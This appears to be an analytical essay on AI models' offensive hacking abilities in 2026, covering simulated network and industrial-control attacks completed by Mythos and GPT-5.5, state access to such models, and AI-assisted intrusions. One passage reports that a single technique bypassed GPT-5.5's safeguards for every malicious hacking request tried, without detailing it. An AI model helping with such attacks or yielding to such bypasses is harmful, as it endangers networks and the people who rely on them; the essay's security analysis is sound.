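Breaking into an organisation takes more than finding or exploiting a flaw. The AI Security Institute came closer to testing the whole task with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. A difference of one attempt is too small to rank the two, but both did clearly better than earlier models, none of which had completed it.

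The simulated network had no defenders. The Decoder noted that it also had no security monitoring, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The result therefore applies best to poorly protected networks. At first, no model completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. By June, Epoch had reported that the later version of Mythos had completed that one too, in three of ten attempts.

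Another practical obstacle is that the models need skilled operators. Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still found skilled people necessary, as Broadcom had. Klarich warned in the article that this would hold attackers back less than defenders, because attackers already understand how attacks work. His point applies strongly to state-backed hackers. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had built its own framework for directing AI agents, and a team like that would not need to learn, as Broadcom did, how to use a model.

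### What states have done with AI since

The obstacle for states in early 2026 was access to the models. Nickel and Miller reported on 7 June that China had asked Anthropic in April for a trial of Mythos and been refused. They cited recent estimates that Beijing would have access to a comparable model, or develop a competitor, within six to 12 months at most. US officials also accused China of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity research company, called the remaining time "a hurricane warning, not a seawall", meaning that it gave defenders a chance to prepare but would not keep anyone out.

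In the June story, Evan Peña, founder of the AI security company Armadin, doubted that there was any time left. He suggested that the Chinese government and other groups were probably already getting similar results, more cheaply, from DeepSeek's V4 model. If he was right, the six to 12 months had little practical meaning. But this was a suspicion, and the story included no example of it. No other known 2026 story by Miller comes closer to describing a state's actual use of AI for hacking.

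GPT-5.5 may have been easier to access than calling it restricted suggests. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute found one technique that bypassed the public version's safeguards for every malicious hacking request it tried. By late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought AI hacking abilities could be limited to well-meaning users.

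The first known real attack of the kind that the testers feared came from criminals. In May, Google said it had stopped a group that had used AI to find and target a previously unknown vulnerability, which could have let the hackers bypass two-factor authentication. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Semafor that people who said the era of such attacks was still coming had misread the facts. The case is not evidence about state-backed hackers, and because Google stopped the group, it shows only an attempt, not damage.

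Evidence about states built up later in the year. Anthropic's September threat report and the November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both describe misuse of AI for hacking, but the general rise the British agency reported can include hacking by criminals as well as governments. The December reports of intrusions into US government networks are more direct evidence about states because they name China as the likely source. No known story under Miller's byline covers those intrusions.

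Those intrusions make the warnings in her May story look more reasonable than they did to the sceptics that month. They do not confirm the story's specific claims about Mythos and GPT-5.5, because a hacking tool can use AI without running on either model or matching what they did in tests. To link the intrusions to those claims, investigators would first have to establish which model the tool used.
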